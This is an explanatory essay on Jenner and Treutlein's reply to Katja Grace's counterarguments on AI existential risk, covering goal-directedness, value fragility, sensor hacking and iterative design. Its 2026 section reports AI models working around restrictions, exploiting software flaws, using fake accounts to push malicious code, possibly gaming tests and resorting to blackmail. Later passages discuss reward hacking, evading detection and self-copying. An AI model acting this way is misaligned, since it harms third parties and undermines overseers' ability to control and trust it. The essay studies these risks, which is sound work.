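# Jenner and Treutlein's reply to Katja Grace's counterarguments on AI existential risk

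## Grace's essay and the claim the reply defends

Two essays published in the second half of 2022 discuss the argument that artificial intelligence more capable than people would probably cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) listed sixteen weak points in the argument ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein (2022) accepted some of her points, disputed others, and restated the argument in a form that they thought avoided most of her objections. All three researchers took the danger seriously but disagreed about how much the argument proves.

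Grace co-founded AI Impacts and was its lead researcher, according to its page *Katja Grace*, and worked on forecasting the effects of human-level AI. In August 2022 CHAI (2022), the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, announced that Jenner and Treutlein would begin doctorates there under Stuart Russell. According to the Future of Life Institute's fellowship profiles, *Erik Jenner* and *Johannes Treutlein*, Jenner had worked on reward learning, which studies how a machine can learn what people want from it. Treutlein was studying whether trained models develop objectives of their own, and whether those objectives persist in situations unlike those in training.

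Grace's essay appeared on the AI Impacts website on 31 August and on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, on 14 October. The reply appeared on LessWrong and its sister site for technical work, the Alignment Forum, on 19 October.

### The basic case

Grace pieced the argument together from conversations with people in the field and general reading, and called it the basic case. She uses "superhuman" to describe a system somewhat more capable than the most capable human, a fairly low threshold.

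The first premise is that any given superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed, for three reasons. Goal-directed behaviour is worth money because a firm can give a goal-directed system an objective and let it work out the steps, whereas a simpler tool would need a person to do the planning. Machine learning may also produce goal-directed systems unintentionally. Finally, "coherence arguments" suggest that a system with some goal-directedness will become more goal-directed over time.

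Coherence arguments rest on the idea of a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. A utility maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility. To find that, multiply the number for each outcome by the probability of the outcome given the action, and add up the results:

$$EU(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

A maximiser prefers an even chance of an outcome worth 10 or one worth 0 to a sure outcome worth 4, because the gamble's expected utility is 5. Some sets of preferences can't be described this way. Someone who prefers an apple to an orange, an orange to a pear, and a pear to an apple will pay a little for each swap and, after three swaps, have the same fruit and less money. A system that can detect such losses has a reason to remove the circular preferences that cause them, and the more of these it removes, the closer it should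 come to maximising a single utility function.

The next step in the basic case is that if superhuman systems do have goals, the outcomes they aim for will probably be "about as bad as an empty universe by human lights". This is a much stronger claim than that their goals will be slightly wrong. It relies largely on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give reasons for the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources. Grace illustrates this with two people, one of whom wants all things to be red and the other all things to be cubes. They could settle for red cubes, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, each has a reason to want the other's share. If we replace one person with a powerful AI and the other with humanity, any goal that more resources would serve looks like a threat. Grace notes that a goal that is easy to satisfy, or that concerns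 only the near future, need not have this effect.

The basic case adds that value may be "fragile", in which case a system with nearly human values would still create a future worth almost nothing. Dangerous goals are also easy to find, and useful for a while. An AI whose only goal is to maximise a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had enough influence to pursue revenue at society's expense. Even if people settled on an acceptable goal, nobody knows how to give a powerful system that goal and no other, and there are theoretical reasons to think training will leave the system with a different one.

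Researchers call these last two worries outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing the right training target, and company revenue is an example of a wrong one. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the trained system to pursue the chosen target. In the worst inner alignment failure Grace mentions, a system understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goal so that people will release it, then pursues its own.

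Both questions come up with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a text predictor into an assistant. A company first trains a network to predict large amounts of text. People then compare pairs of the network's answers and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from those choices to predict which answers people prefer, and the company adjusts the original network until its answers score well with the reward model. The outer question is whether human preference is a good enough stand-in for how good an answer is. The inner question is what the network has learned to pursue, which could be something that merely correlated with high scores during training. *Success without dignity*, an essay on avoiding an AI catastrophe, considers this kind of training, with the reinforcement "refereed by humans", and describes danger as likely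 by default but not assured. It says much depends on how accurate the human referees are.

The remaining premise of the basic case is that if most goal-directed superhuman systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because those systems could take control of it from humans. Grace describes a fast route and a slow one, either of which would be enough for the case. AI might destroy humanity quickly through far superior technology and strategy, perhaps after an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves. Or AI systems might gather money and influence over a longer period, by being more intelligent than the people they compete with, until people no longer decide what happens.

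### The sixteen counterarguments and Grace's conclusion

Grace sorted her counterarguments into four groups, one for each premise and one for the argument as a whole.

- Group A, on goal-directedness: the word covers several different concepts; nobody has measured how strong the pressures towards it are, or how much of it is dangerous.
- Group B, on values: small differences from human values may not be catastrophic; AI may learn values that differ only slightly from human ones; value may not be fragile; AI systems may have only short-term goals.
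- Group C, on power: human success does not come from individual intelligence; people with AI tools may nearly keep up with AI agents; people may not trust AI agents with important work; some tasks leave little room to do better than humans; intelligence may not outweigh other advantages; for most goals, taking over the universe may not be worth the trouble; the quantity of new AI thinking is an open empirical question; so is the speed at which AI will improve; key concepts such as "control" are vague.
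- Group D, on the whole argument: the same reasoning would show that corporations are an existential threat.

Grace presents these as gaps and avoids calling them refutations. She allows that someone may already have filled a given gap in writing she had not read, and that she might herself expect a particular gap to be fillable. After each one, she sketches what the world might look like if that gap matters. For the vagueness of the key concepts, she describes people thinking harder and finding that the worry was confused, much as happened with the "population bomb".

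Grace concluded with a guess that enough of the uncertainties might resolve in dangerous directions that "existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern". At the time, she did not see how anyone "would come to think it was overwhelmingly likely".

In an interview with van der Merwe and Stafforini for their newsletter *Future Matters* around New Year 2023, Grace said her standing estimate of the probability of doom from AI was 7%. Her quick intuitive guess was close to that, maybe 10%. She trusted herself less than usual on this question because of the high stakes and the social pressure to hold certain beliefs. She got the 7% by putting probabilities on different parts of the arguments and combining them. Each premise of the basic case takes the previous one as given, so the probabilities multiply. Someone who gave each of the three premises 40%, to take an arbitrary figure, would end up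 at about 6%.

In the same interview she said that the case as laid out is not sufficient, but that this is not an argument that bad things won't happen. She has not become a sceptic since. In May 2026 she recommended a podcast version of what she calls her own case for existential risk from AI (Grace 2026, *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*).

### A conditional thesis

Jenner and Treutlein took the essay's main claim to be that the whole argument might be wrong and things might just be fine, and they replied to that claim. Grace's own conclusion was weaker, though a reader could easily come away with the stronger one after reading about sixteen gaps in the argument. Jenner and Treutlein had also noticed that her points resonated with many people.

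Jenner and Treutlein argue that current alignment techniques are likely insufficient, and that AI development without big advances in alignment will probably lead to an existential catastrophe eventually. They do not claim that their supporting points are original. They think most of the gaps Grace identifies either have been answered elsewhere or disappear in a slightly different version of the argument.

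Jenner and Treutlein also deliberately leave out four questions, according to an AI-generated abstract of their reply: how difficult the alignment problems are, how likely it is that solutions will arrive without the efforts of longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future), when a catastrophe would happen, and exactly how probable it is.

Without answers to those questions the thesis is not a forecast. It describes a world in which development continues and alignment research makes no big advance, and it comes with no estimate of how likely that world is. Grace's conclusion is about the future as it will actually go, including whatever researchers and governments do in the meantime. Write $N$ for "development proceeds without big advances in alignment" and $C$ for an existential catastrophe from AI. Then

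$$P(C)=P(N)\,P(C\mid N)+P(\text{not }N)\,P(C\mid \text{not }N)$$

Jenner and Treutlein claim that $P(C\mid N)$ is above one half, while Grace's numbers are for $P(C)$, so both can be right. As a hypothetical example, suppose $N$ has a probability of 10%, and catastrophe is 60% likely with $N$ and 2% likely without it. Then $P(C)$ is 6% plus 1.8%, or 7.8%, which is within the range Grace gave in the interview.

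If $P(C)$ is 7% and $P(C\mid N)$ is more than 50%, then $P(N)$ must be below 14%, or below 20% with Grace's higher figure of 10%. Anyone who accepts both claims must therefore be fairly confident that alignment research will make big advances or that development will stop before it becomes dangerous. Grace had some interest in the second possibility. In another essay from this period, which Van der Merwe and Stafforini also summarise, she urges people worried about AI risk to consider advocating a slowdown.

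The disagreement is still substantive, because several of the counterarguments, if they succeed, count against the conditional claim itself. For example, if ordinary training already produces values close enough to human ones, nobody needs a big advance. Grace told van der Merwe and Stafforini that the question of how close an attempt at human values would get felt pretty important to her own assessment. On the other side, *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe* defends a similar conditional at greater length, arguing in part that training on outward behaviour is an extremely imprecise way to specify goals.

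Some researchers have since moved away from the conditional. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. This may not contradict Jenner and Treutlein's claim, because extinction is narrower than existential catastrophe and, more importantly, they were writing about the techniques of 2022. Work done since then might count as the big advances they said were missing. Because they don't specify how big an advance has to be, it is hard to tell whether later optimism contradicts their thesis or only means that its condition no longer holds.

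Jenner and Treutlein amend the basic case in two places to defend the thesis. First, they call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective, however it works internally, which lets them leave utility maximisation out of the argument. Second, where Grace asks what a "somewhat" superhuman AI could do, they argue that people will keep building more capable systems until those systems can disempower humanity.

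## Goal-directed systems and increasingly hard objectives

### Weak pseudo-agents

The first premise of the basic case uses "goal-directed" in two senses. Firms have reason to want systems that can plan for themselves, but the rest of the argument depends on systems that would take any opportunity to further their objective, including taking control of the world's resources. A utility maximiser would behave that way for many possible goals, but always computing the best action is intractable, so no physical system is a true maximiser. Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without being a utility maximiser, including people. She illustrates the range with thermostats. The simplest switches the heating on and off, a cleverer one also controls the windows, and the most extreme upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees.

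Grace thinks many useful machines may be only weakly goal-directed. A weak pseudo-agent, in her terms, makes an objective much more likely without searching for novel ways to reach it or making itself more consistent. Her example is a machine built from a huge number of if-then rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". With enough well-chosen rules, it would reliably tidy a house, but it wouldn't discover a strange new way of tidying and might fail in an unfamiliar building. None of its rules would lead it to try to improve itself, so it would have no tendency to become a maximiser. Buyers might prefer such a machine. Grace notes that employers would often rather have staff who predictably follow rules than staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

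She also objects that the pressures towards goal-directedness are finite, and nobody knows how strong they are or how strong they would need to be. Even a system that tries to become more coherent may not succeed. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and decides to value them exactly as much as pears, but its preferences still run in a circle. Goal-directedness can also level off under a pressure that never stops. If it rose by one unit in the first year, half a unit in the second, a quarter in the third and so on, the total would approach two but never exceed it.

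In her interview with van der Merwe and Stafforini, Grace speculated that people in her community tend to expect such forces to be "either infinitely intense or zero". She pointed out that people also have incentives to become more agentic, and said they may be doing so, but so slowly that it is arguably not one of the main things happening in the world.

One could answer her by arguing that the pressure is intense. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, another response to her essay, accepts that the first generation of general AI might consist of pseudo-agents. It predicts that a system that became superintelligent by rapidly modifying itself would keep doing so until no easy change looked worthwhile, and would by then be close to a utility maximiser. But it allows that if many pseudo-agents design one another's successors in something like an economy, trust and reliability might matter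 more than coherence and push towards less agency. This defence therefore depends on how AI systems improve.

### From a weak definition to dangerous routes

Jenner and Treutlein avoid that dependence by defining goal-directed systems only by their behaviour, as systems that fairly reliably bring about some objective. The house-tidying machine and a thermostat both qualify. Jenner and Treutlein expect people to build such systems because people want things done.

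The definition also covers a system that only gives advice, because Jenner and Treutlein treat the adviser and the people who carry out its plans as one goal-directed system. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay on why trial and error might not make AI safe, gives a hypothetical case in which such a combination could do great harm. Someone asks a language model for a cheap fusion generator to build in a garage, and the design works, so they share it online. The generator is easy to turn into a bomb, but nobody thought to check for this. The people involved could have refused to build it only if they had seen the danger.

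Jenner and Treutlein concede that weak pseudo-agents can be safe when the objective is easy. For example, a system can reliably drive a car from one place to another without threatening anyone. But they argue that a system that reliably achieved an objective humanity as a whole cannot currently achieve would, "almost tautologically", have to find "new and strange routes" to it. Such a system could therefore not be a weak pseudo-agent. They add that most of these routes contain steps that look like acquiring resources or manipulating people.

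The claim about new routes is close to true by definition, since a system that succeeds where every known route fails must have used an unknown one. But humanity may know how to do something and lack the labour, in which case the "new" route could be a familiar one on a much larger scale. Also, the system that follows a route need not be the one that found it. A training process might search through millions of possibilities and produce a machine that, like Grace's house-tidier, only reacts. The claim therefore implies that a search took place, but not that the finished system continues to search.

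The claim about resources and manipulation, by contrast, is about how hard objectives are achieved, and it could be false. It is also ambiguous, because renting a laboratory and seizing one both count as acquiring resources. A medical charity raises money and persuades people to join trials without threatening humanity. For the argument to work, the system's steps toward its objective must be ones that people would reject if they understood them, and the system must be able to take them anyway.

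Some very hard objectives offer few such steps. An AI system that proved a theorem mathematicians had failed to prove for decades would have found a new method, but the method would consist of mathematics. A proof is text that is either valid or not, and writing one doesn't require anybody's cooperation or property. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't make an objective dangerous. Preventing all diseases would require laboratories, factories and patients, so it would give a system many more occasions to acquire resources or influence people.

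Even if most routes are dangerous, a system need not be likely to take one. Write $q(r)$ for the probability that it takes route $r$, and $D$ for the set of dangerous routes. Then

$$P(\text{dangerous route})=\sum_{r\in D}q(r)$$

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 routes to some objective are dangerous. A system that chose at random would take a dangerous one 90% of the time. If training made each harmless route fifty times as likely as each dangerous one, the system would take a dangerous route about 15% of the time (900 out of 5,900). Jenner and Treutlein accept that it should be possible to build a system that reaches a hard objective safely, but they think nobody yet knows how. They point out that training present-day systems to achieve objectives routinely produces unintended side effects, which they expect to become more dangerous as objectives demand more capability.

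Jenner and Treutlein's weak definition makes the first premise easy to accept, since almost everyone will agree that people will build systems that are goal-directed in this sense. But to conclude that these systems are dangerous, someone must also show that systems pursuing hard objectives will tend to do so in harmful ways. If goal-directed systems are instead defined as utility maximisers, a drive to acquire resources follows fairly directly for many goals, but it is difficult to show that anyone would build such a system.

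*Two Tales of AI Takeover* explains why a sceptic might reject the argument at this point. Its example is a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it. If experimenters move the rat six steps away and it walks six steps, describing the rat as having a goal is useful. The essay predicts that AI systems will have goals in this sense, aiming consistently at something and getting around obstacles. It distinguishes this from "Consequentialist Planning", in which a system forms preferences about the world that apply in every context and extend beyond its current task, then plans to satisfy them. The essay argues that the usual reasons for expecting training to produce such planning are unconvincing. Jenner and Treutlein's argument doesn't strictly need such planning, since a system could manipulate someone just to finish today's task. But without longer-term preferences, the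 system has less reason to keep power afterwards.

Behavioural definitions also have problems. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examined a formal measure on which a system is more goal-directed towards an outcome the better its behaviour is predicted by assuming that it is optimising for that outcome. In one test case, a black hole will swallow a mouse in a maze whichever way it turns, so random wandering looks the same as an expert search for black holes. They also ask how an observer could tell the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin. They conclude that goal-directedness isn't an objective property that anyone can measure, and that such measures only show how well a chosen model fits a system.

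Jenner and Treutlein's version is looser and based on results, so it separates goals from abilities even less clearly. This matters little in an argument about what capable systems will bring about. Similar goals are also hard to tell apart, which is a more serious problem for them. A system whose goal is "finish the task" and one whose goal is "finish the task by permitted means" behave identically until the permitted means run out.

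### Why the objectives would get harder

Jenner and Treutlein give two reasons to expect that people will pursue hard objectives even if easy ones are safe. Some things people want, such as preventing all diseases, are hard in themselves, and others become harder through competition. They argue that people will at some point want AI to do things more difficult than disempowering humanity, and will build systems capable enough to be dangerous if unaligned. They assume that such systems are technically feasible, but note that many sceptics would dispute this.

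Jenner and Treutlein illustrate competition with an election, an example from Grace's own list of things people might use AI for. Suppose two parties each have half the vote, and an AI system for placing advertisements wins over four voters in every hundred for whichever party uses it. The first party to buy the system wins by 54 to 46. When its rival buys an equally good one, the vote is level again. The first party must now beat an opponent with a powerful advertising system, which is a harder objective than the one it started with, and it needs a better system to regain its lead. Neither party has gained overall, but either would lose the election if it alone gave up its system.

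In a contest, no fixed level of ability is enough as opponents improve, whereas driving to the station doesn't get harder when the neighbours learn to drive. The race could still end, because only so many voters are open to persuasion and a legislature could restrict the advertisements. But running out of persuadable voters would not necessarily make things safer, because the objective "win the election" doesn't limit a system to advertising, and the remaining routes may be worse.

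The comparison with disempowering humanity assumes that tasks can be ranked roughly on a single scale of difficulty. A system might be far better than people at designing drugs but poor at deceiving anyone, so it could achieve a harder objective and still be unable to disempower humanity. The comparison is more convincing for general-purpose systems whose developers improve many abilities together.

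Jenner and Treutlein use the same idea to answer Grace's point that the forces pushing toward goal-directed AI are of unknown strength. They set timing aside and ask whether humanity will ever reach a state that is permanently safe from AI. That might require an objective such as preventing anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. They suspect this objective is so hard that plans to achieve it would be catastrophic by default, though they call this a fuzzy intuition and a possible crux. Grace had asked for measurements of how strong the forces are and how goal-directed an AI must be to be dangerous. Their answer measures neither, and relies on people continuing to want harder things until AI becomes that goal-directed.

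### Side effects as a brake

Grace had already described something that might stop the climb. If very goal-directed systems tend to do damage, they will disappoint their owners in small ways long before they destroy the world. Suppose a firm chooses a degree of goal-directedness $g$. Let $B(g)$ be the value of the system's work, $C(g)$ the damage to the firm and $E(g)$ the damage to everyone else. The firm will stop where a little more goal-directedness brings as much extra damage to itself as extra value:

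$$B'(g)=C'(g)$$

Society would be better off if the increase in agency stopped earlier, where $B'(g)=C'(g)+E'(g)$. Grace acknowledges this gap and expects more agency than would be good for society, but she sees no reason to think the degree would be very high.

Jenner and Treutlein agree that people will mostly not build systems that they know will have bad outcomes. But a firm can only respond to damage it knows about, so this restraint depends on iterative design, in which engineers build something, observe how it fails and fix it. Drawing on Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*, they describe two ways this process could fail. People might not notice that outcomes are getting worse, and gradually end up in a world that contains almost nothing of value. Or alignment techniques might work up to some level of capability and then fail suddenly and irreversibly.

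Slow drift can start with reasonable-looking measurements. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* quotes a passage from Christiano in which police forces reduce complaints, eventually by suppressing them and creating a false sense of security. The essay adds the case of a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. They write programs that fail silently, so the dashboard improves while the customers' experience gets worse. According to the essay, reinforcement learning from human feedback works similarly, because it trains away the faults that people notice and makes the remaining ones harder to see. Sensor hacking, in which an AI makes the measurements look good while the real situation is bad, would be an extreme case. Some harms are also slow to appear, as with leaded petrol, where no brief laboratory test could have revealed the effects of decades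 of exposure.

One objection is that organisations often hide problems from themselves, yet humanity has survived. Jenner and Treutlein reply that humanity was hard to wipe out with twentieth-century abilities. That is fair, but it means past experience is weak evidence either way. They call the matter an important potential crux. In their view, iterative design only has to work until people can hand alignment research over to AI systems or use AI for a "pivotal act", a single step that removes the danger from other AI projects. They think it will quite likely fail before then.

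### Workarounds in 2026

Recent AI systems have used unwanted methods even on easy tasks, such as ordinary web searches and form-filling. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to get around a web tool's limits. In most cases the model couldn't finish the task as instructed and worked around the restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It thought clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but acknowledged that people give models ambiguous tasks every day.

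This complicates Jenner and Treutlein's concession about easy objectives. An easy task becomes hard when the permitted way of doing it is blocked, and a system good at getting around obstacles may then treat a rule as another obstacle. This also counts against the hope that the market would settle on weak pseudo-agents, because these models do look for new ways to complete a task, though nothing in the cases suggests that they were making themselves more consistent.

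In a more serious case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one incident it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). This manipulation served a narrow technical goal, and there was no sign that the model was pursuing anything beyond it.

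Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" as one of the alignment problems behind this and similar incidents. It also cautions that cyber evaluations are unusually likely to produce such behaviour, because they favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and because evaluators run them many thousands of times. The one-in-five figure is therefore a poor guide to everyday use, but it is still good evidence that a model can take a harmful route without being a utility maximiser or having long-term ambitions.

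### Whether developers notice in time

Some of these failures made people more cautious. The UK institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests, and Anthropic decided to turn off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring measures. Both changes are examples of iterative design, but they limit what a model can reach during a test without changing the model itself.

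There is also evidence that AI can help fix alignment failures. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked without supervision on ten categories of failure, searching the literature, proposing methods and training models. In all ten, it found changes that improved scores on the target benchmarks without making the models less capable. This is directly relevant to Jenner and Treutlein's crux, since iterative design only has to work until AI can take over the research. However, the benchmarks measure known failures, and better scores don't guarantee better behaviour in situations no benchmark covers. After Anthropic reported substantial progress on tests in which earlier models had resorted to blackmail, its researchers found other concerning behaviour in new simulated settings.

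Detection can be slow even when a company is looking for problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after an evaluation partner mistakenly gave the models internet access. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. The fourth dated from January, and the company found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe, which is more reassuring about the number of incidents than about the seven months it took to find the fourth.

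It can also be unclear whether a fix has worked. Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have recognised that they were being tested, in which case the better results wouldn't show that the problem was fixed.

METR's researchers had broader doubts. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and drew only on the company's internal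 report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

If the risk is low only because capability is limited, the reassurance is temporary, and Jenner and Treutlein's worry about techniques that work only up to a certain level remains open. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

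## How close learned goals must come to human values

The basic case for AI existential risk depends on superhuman systems having goals bad enough to ruin the future. Grace accepts that training won't reproduce human values exactly. She asks how close it has to come, and thinks nobody has shown that it will fall short.

### Values as a region

People disagree about values, and Grace thinks some would still disagree however long they reflected. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Human values therefore cover a region, and an AI with values inside it would be no worse in expectation than another human deciding the future. A larger region around it includes values that people or AIs could hold and still behave acceptably because of incentives. For example, particularly evil people mostly do nothing too objectionable because it isn't in their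 interest. Grace expects this outer region to be smaller for more capable creatures.

Grace writes $d$ for the distance between the values people try to train into an AI and the values it ends up with. A limited number of examples makes $d$ larger, because the system has to guess at the cases in between. If training produces a deceptive system, $d$ could be any size. Otherwise, she thinks $d$ may be very small, since more data reduces it. She also couldn't describe a disastrous utility function that was close enough to a human one to come out of extensive training. She asks whether it would belong to an AI with a slightly different concept of justice, or one that valued satisfaction a little too much relative to joy.

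The usual answer is that value is fragile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that if a utility function left out boredom, the highest-scoring future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that this example removes a whole component of value, so it is little evidence about smaller errors, which she thinks are the relevant ones for a system that learns from a lot of data.

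### When small errors are harmless

Jenner and Treutlein concede that some small differences are fine, and the concession has a short proof. Let $U$ be the true utility function and $U'$ the proxy that the AI optimises. Suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$|U(s)-U'(s)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every state } s$$

Let $s^*$ be the best state under $U$, and $s'$ the best under $U'$. Then

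$$U(s')\ge U'(s')-\varepsilon\ge U'(s^*)-\varepsilon\ge U(s^*)-2\varepsilon$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because no state has a higher proxy score than $s'$. The loss from optimising the proxy is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the loss is at most 0.2, however many states there are and however thoroughly the AI searches them.

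The proof requires the error to be small in every state, but Jenner and Treutlein expect training to produce a proxy that is almost perfect in situations people easily understand and completely wrong in a few others. Their main example is sensor hacking, which a reward model will score highly because it learns from the judgments of people who see only the faked readings.

Suppose an AI chooses among 1,000 plans. For 999 of them the proxy is wrong by at most 0.1, and none of these scores above 10. The remaining plan hacks the sensors. It is worth −100, but its proxy score is 10.5, an error of 110.5. The average error is at most

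$$\frac{999\times0.1+110.5}{1000}\approx0.21$$

The proxy looks excellent by that measure, yet an AI that picks the highest-scoring plan will pick the disaster. The bound still holds, but $\varepsilon$ is now 110.5, so it guarantees only that the loss is at most 221.

The danger grows with the number of plans the AI considers. If it looks at ten plans at random and takes the best-scoring one, it has a 1% chance of choosing the disastrous plan. The chance is 10% with 100 plans and 100% with all 1,000. Testing is unlikely to catch the disastrous plan, since an inspector who checks 50 plans at random will miss it 95% of the time. Even an inspector who checks it may approve it, because it works by fooling whoever reads the sensors.

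Jenner and Treutlein think the differences between people are closer to the harmless kind, since presumably everyone would dislike sensor hacking if they knew about it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is less sure that people's values would stay close under extreme optimisation. In *An even deeper atheism*, he discusses "extremal Goodhart", the idea that two utility functions can agree across ordinary options but diverge when someone searches a much larger space for the maximum. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians mainly want to prevent suffering. They agree about many everyday choices, but at the extreme classical utilitarians want a universe full of bliss and negative utilitarians want an empty one. If the fragility argument applies to people too, Grace's region is less reassuring than it seems. Or the argument may be too strong, since few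 of us think a future shaped by someone else's values would be worthless.

### What more data can't fix

Grace's hope that $d$ will shrink with more data raises the question of what the training data measure. Write $A(s)$ for how much people would approve of a state given what they can see of it. For any state,

$$|U'(s)-U(s)|\le|U'(s)-A(s)|+|A(s)-U(s)|$$

More examples reduce the first term on the right, the error in learning what people approve of, but not the second, the gap between what people approve of and what is good. If a hacked sensor and a working one give the same readings, human judges will give both outcomes the same rating, no matter how many examples they rate.

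Jenner and Treutlein argue that even if a system learned perfectly what people would say in any comparison, optimising for those answers would be unsafe, so they don't regard limited data as the core problem. People want outcomes they would still call good if they knew more and had more time to think, and nobody has a training signal for that.

Jenner and Treutlein add that an AI might know that it isn't doing what people want. That knowledge helps only if developers can get the AI to act on its best understanding of human wishes instead of a proxy it learned in training. They also expect inner misalignment to be a big problem without specific countermeasures, though they are unsure how hard those will be to find. They didn't argue that deceptive systems are likely, because Grace gave no argument against them, so this part of the reply is an assertion.

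In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) describes how both problems might arise in a future AI that learns mainly by reinforcement. A reward based on human judgments can't distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught doing bad things", and Byrnes expects the AI to learn the second. The AI would also evaluate new plans with its own learned estimate of reward. If that estimate is wrong about an ordinary plan, the actual reward will correct it afterwards, but the correction comes too late if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its reward function.

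Jenner and Treutlein acknowledge that a trained agent may not optimise its reward signal at all. Training reinforces whatever the system did when it scored well, which needn't make it search for the highest possible score. In the example above, the AI would then choose the sensor-hacking plan only if it had come across something similar during training or had come to want that sort of outcome for another reason.

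Byrnes thinks current language models are fairly safe partly for this reason. They get most of their abilities from imitating human text, and reinforcement learning from human feedback only nudges them towards the more helpful patterns, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Optimising much harder against the reward model exploits its errors, but this tends to produce harmless nonsense, such as one word repeated. Byrnes expects this protection to weaken as reinforcement learning contributes more of an AI's ability.

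One commenter on the reply still worried more about having too few samples of human preferences than about sensor hacking or inner misalignment, but acknowledged that this view was unpopular. One of the two respondents answered, "I'd now guess I dismissed this too quickly". Offhand, he gave two reasons for being less concerned. Larger pretrained models should more easily produce things people approve of, and a shortage of samples should cause visibly bad behaviour, which developers could fix by iterative design. The commenter objected that models might not become good enough in time, and that developers already couldn't tell whether a model was aligned but would deploy it anyway. The second objection is stronger, because a visible fault protects people only if someone delays the release because of it.

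### Faces and face detectors

Grace's most vivid evidence that AI can learn complicated human concepts is a website of computer-generated faces. Almost none of them are obviously misshapen, although she once saw one that was neon green goo. She says one could call faces fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face, but leaving out the nose is a mistake a child makes when drawing from memory. She suggests that leaving boredom out of human values is a similar mistake, which someone might make when writing them down from memory but a system trained on plenty of data probably wouldn't.

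The website's software comes from training two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish those images from real photographs. Jenner and Treutlein reply that the generator only produces more samples of something that already exists in large numbers, whereas there are no examples of superhuman performance to copy. The obvious alternative is to search for whatever the discriminator scores highest, but with current discriminators, the highest-scoring image is not a face.

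Commenters had already argued about this under Grace's LessWrong post. One pointed out that a generator given the most probable random input produces a normal face. Another replied that the most typical example is the wrong one to look at, because producing a really good essay requires recognising quality, and the most probable essay would be useless (probably a single word, repeated). The first side answered that image generators can do both, using a model of realistic images to keep the results sensible and a classifier to steer them towards the desired category. Perhaps an AI could plan in the same way.

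The critic accepted that this helps but said it trades quality for typicality, which matters little with faces because they are common in the training data. He predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would struggle to produce good faces, even with a face classifier to guide it. Most good futures would also look strange to us now, so an AI that stuck to typical plans couldn't reach them.

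Another commenter defended Grace on narrower grounds, arguing that she had claimed only that learned models of complicated things don't leave out anything important, not that face detectors withstand a determined search for their errors. The commenter thought modern machine learning supports her claim. Others objected that the worry had always been whether an AI would care about human values, not whether it would understand them. But in 2008 Yudkowsky had written that the real problem was "one of communication", meaning that no training data could fully convey a category like "good". If labelled examples convey such categories better than he expected, part of the older argument is weaker.

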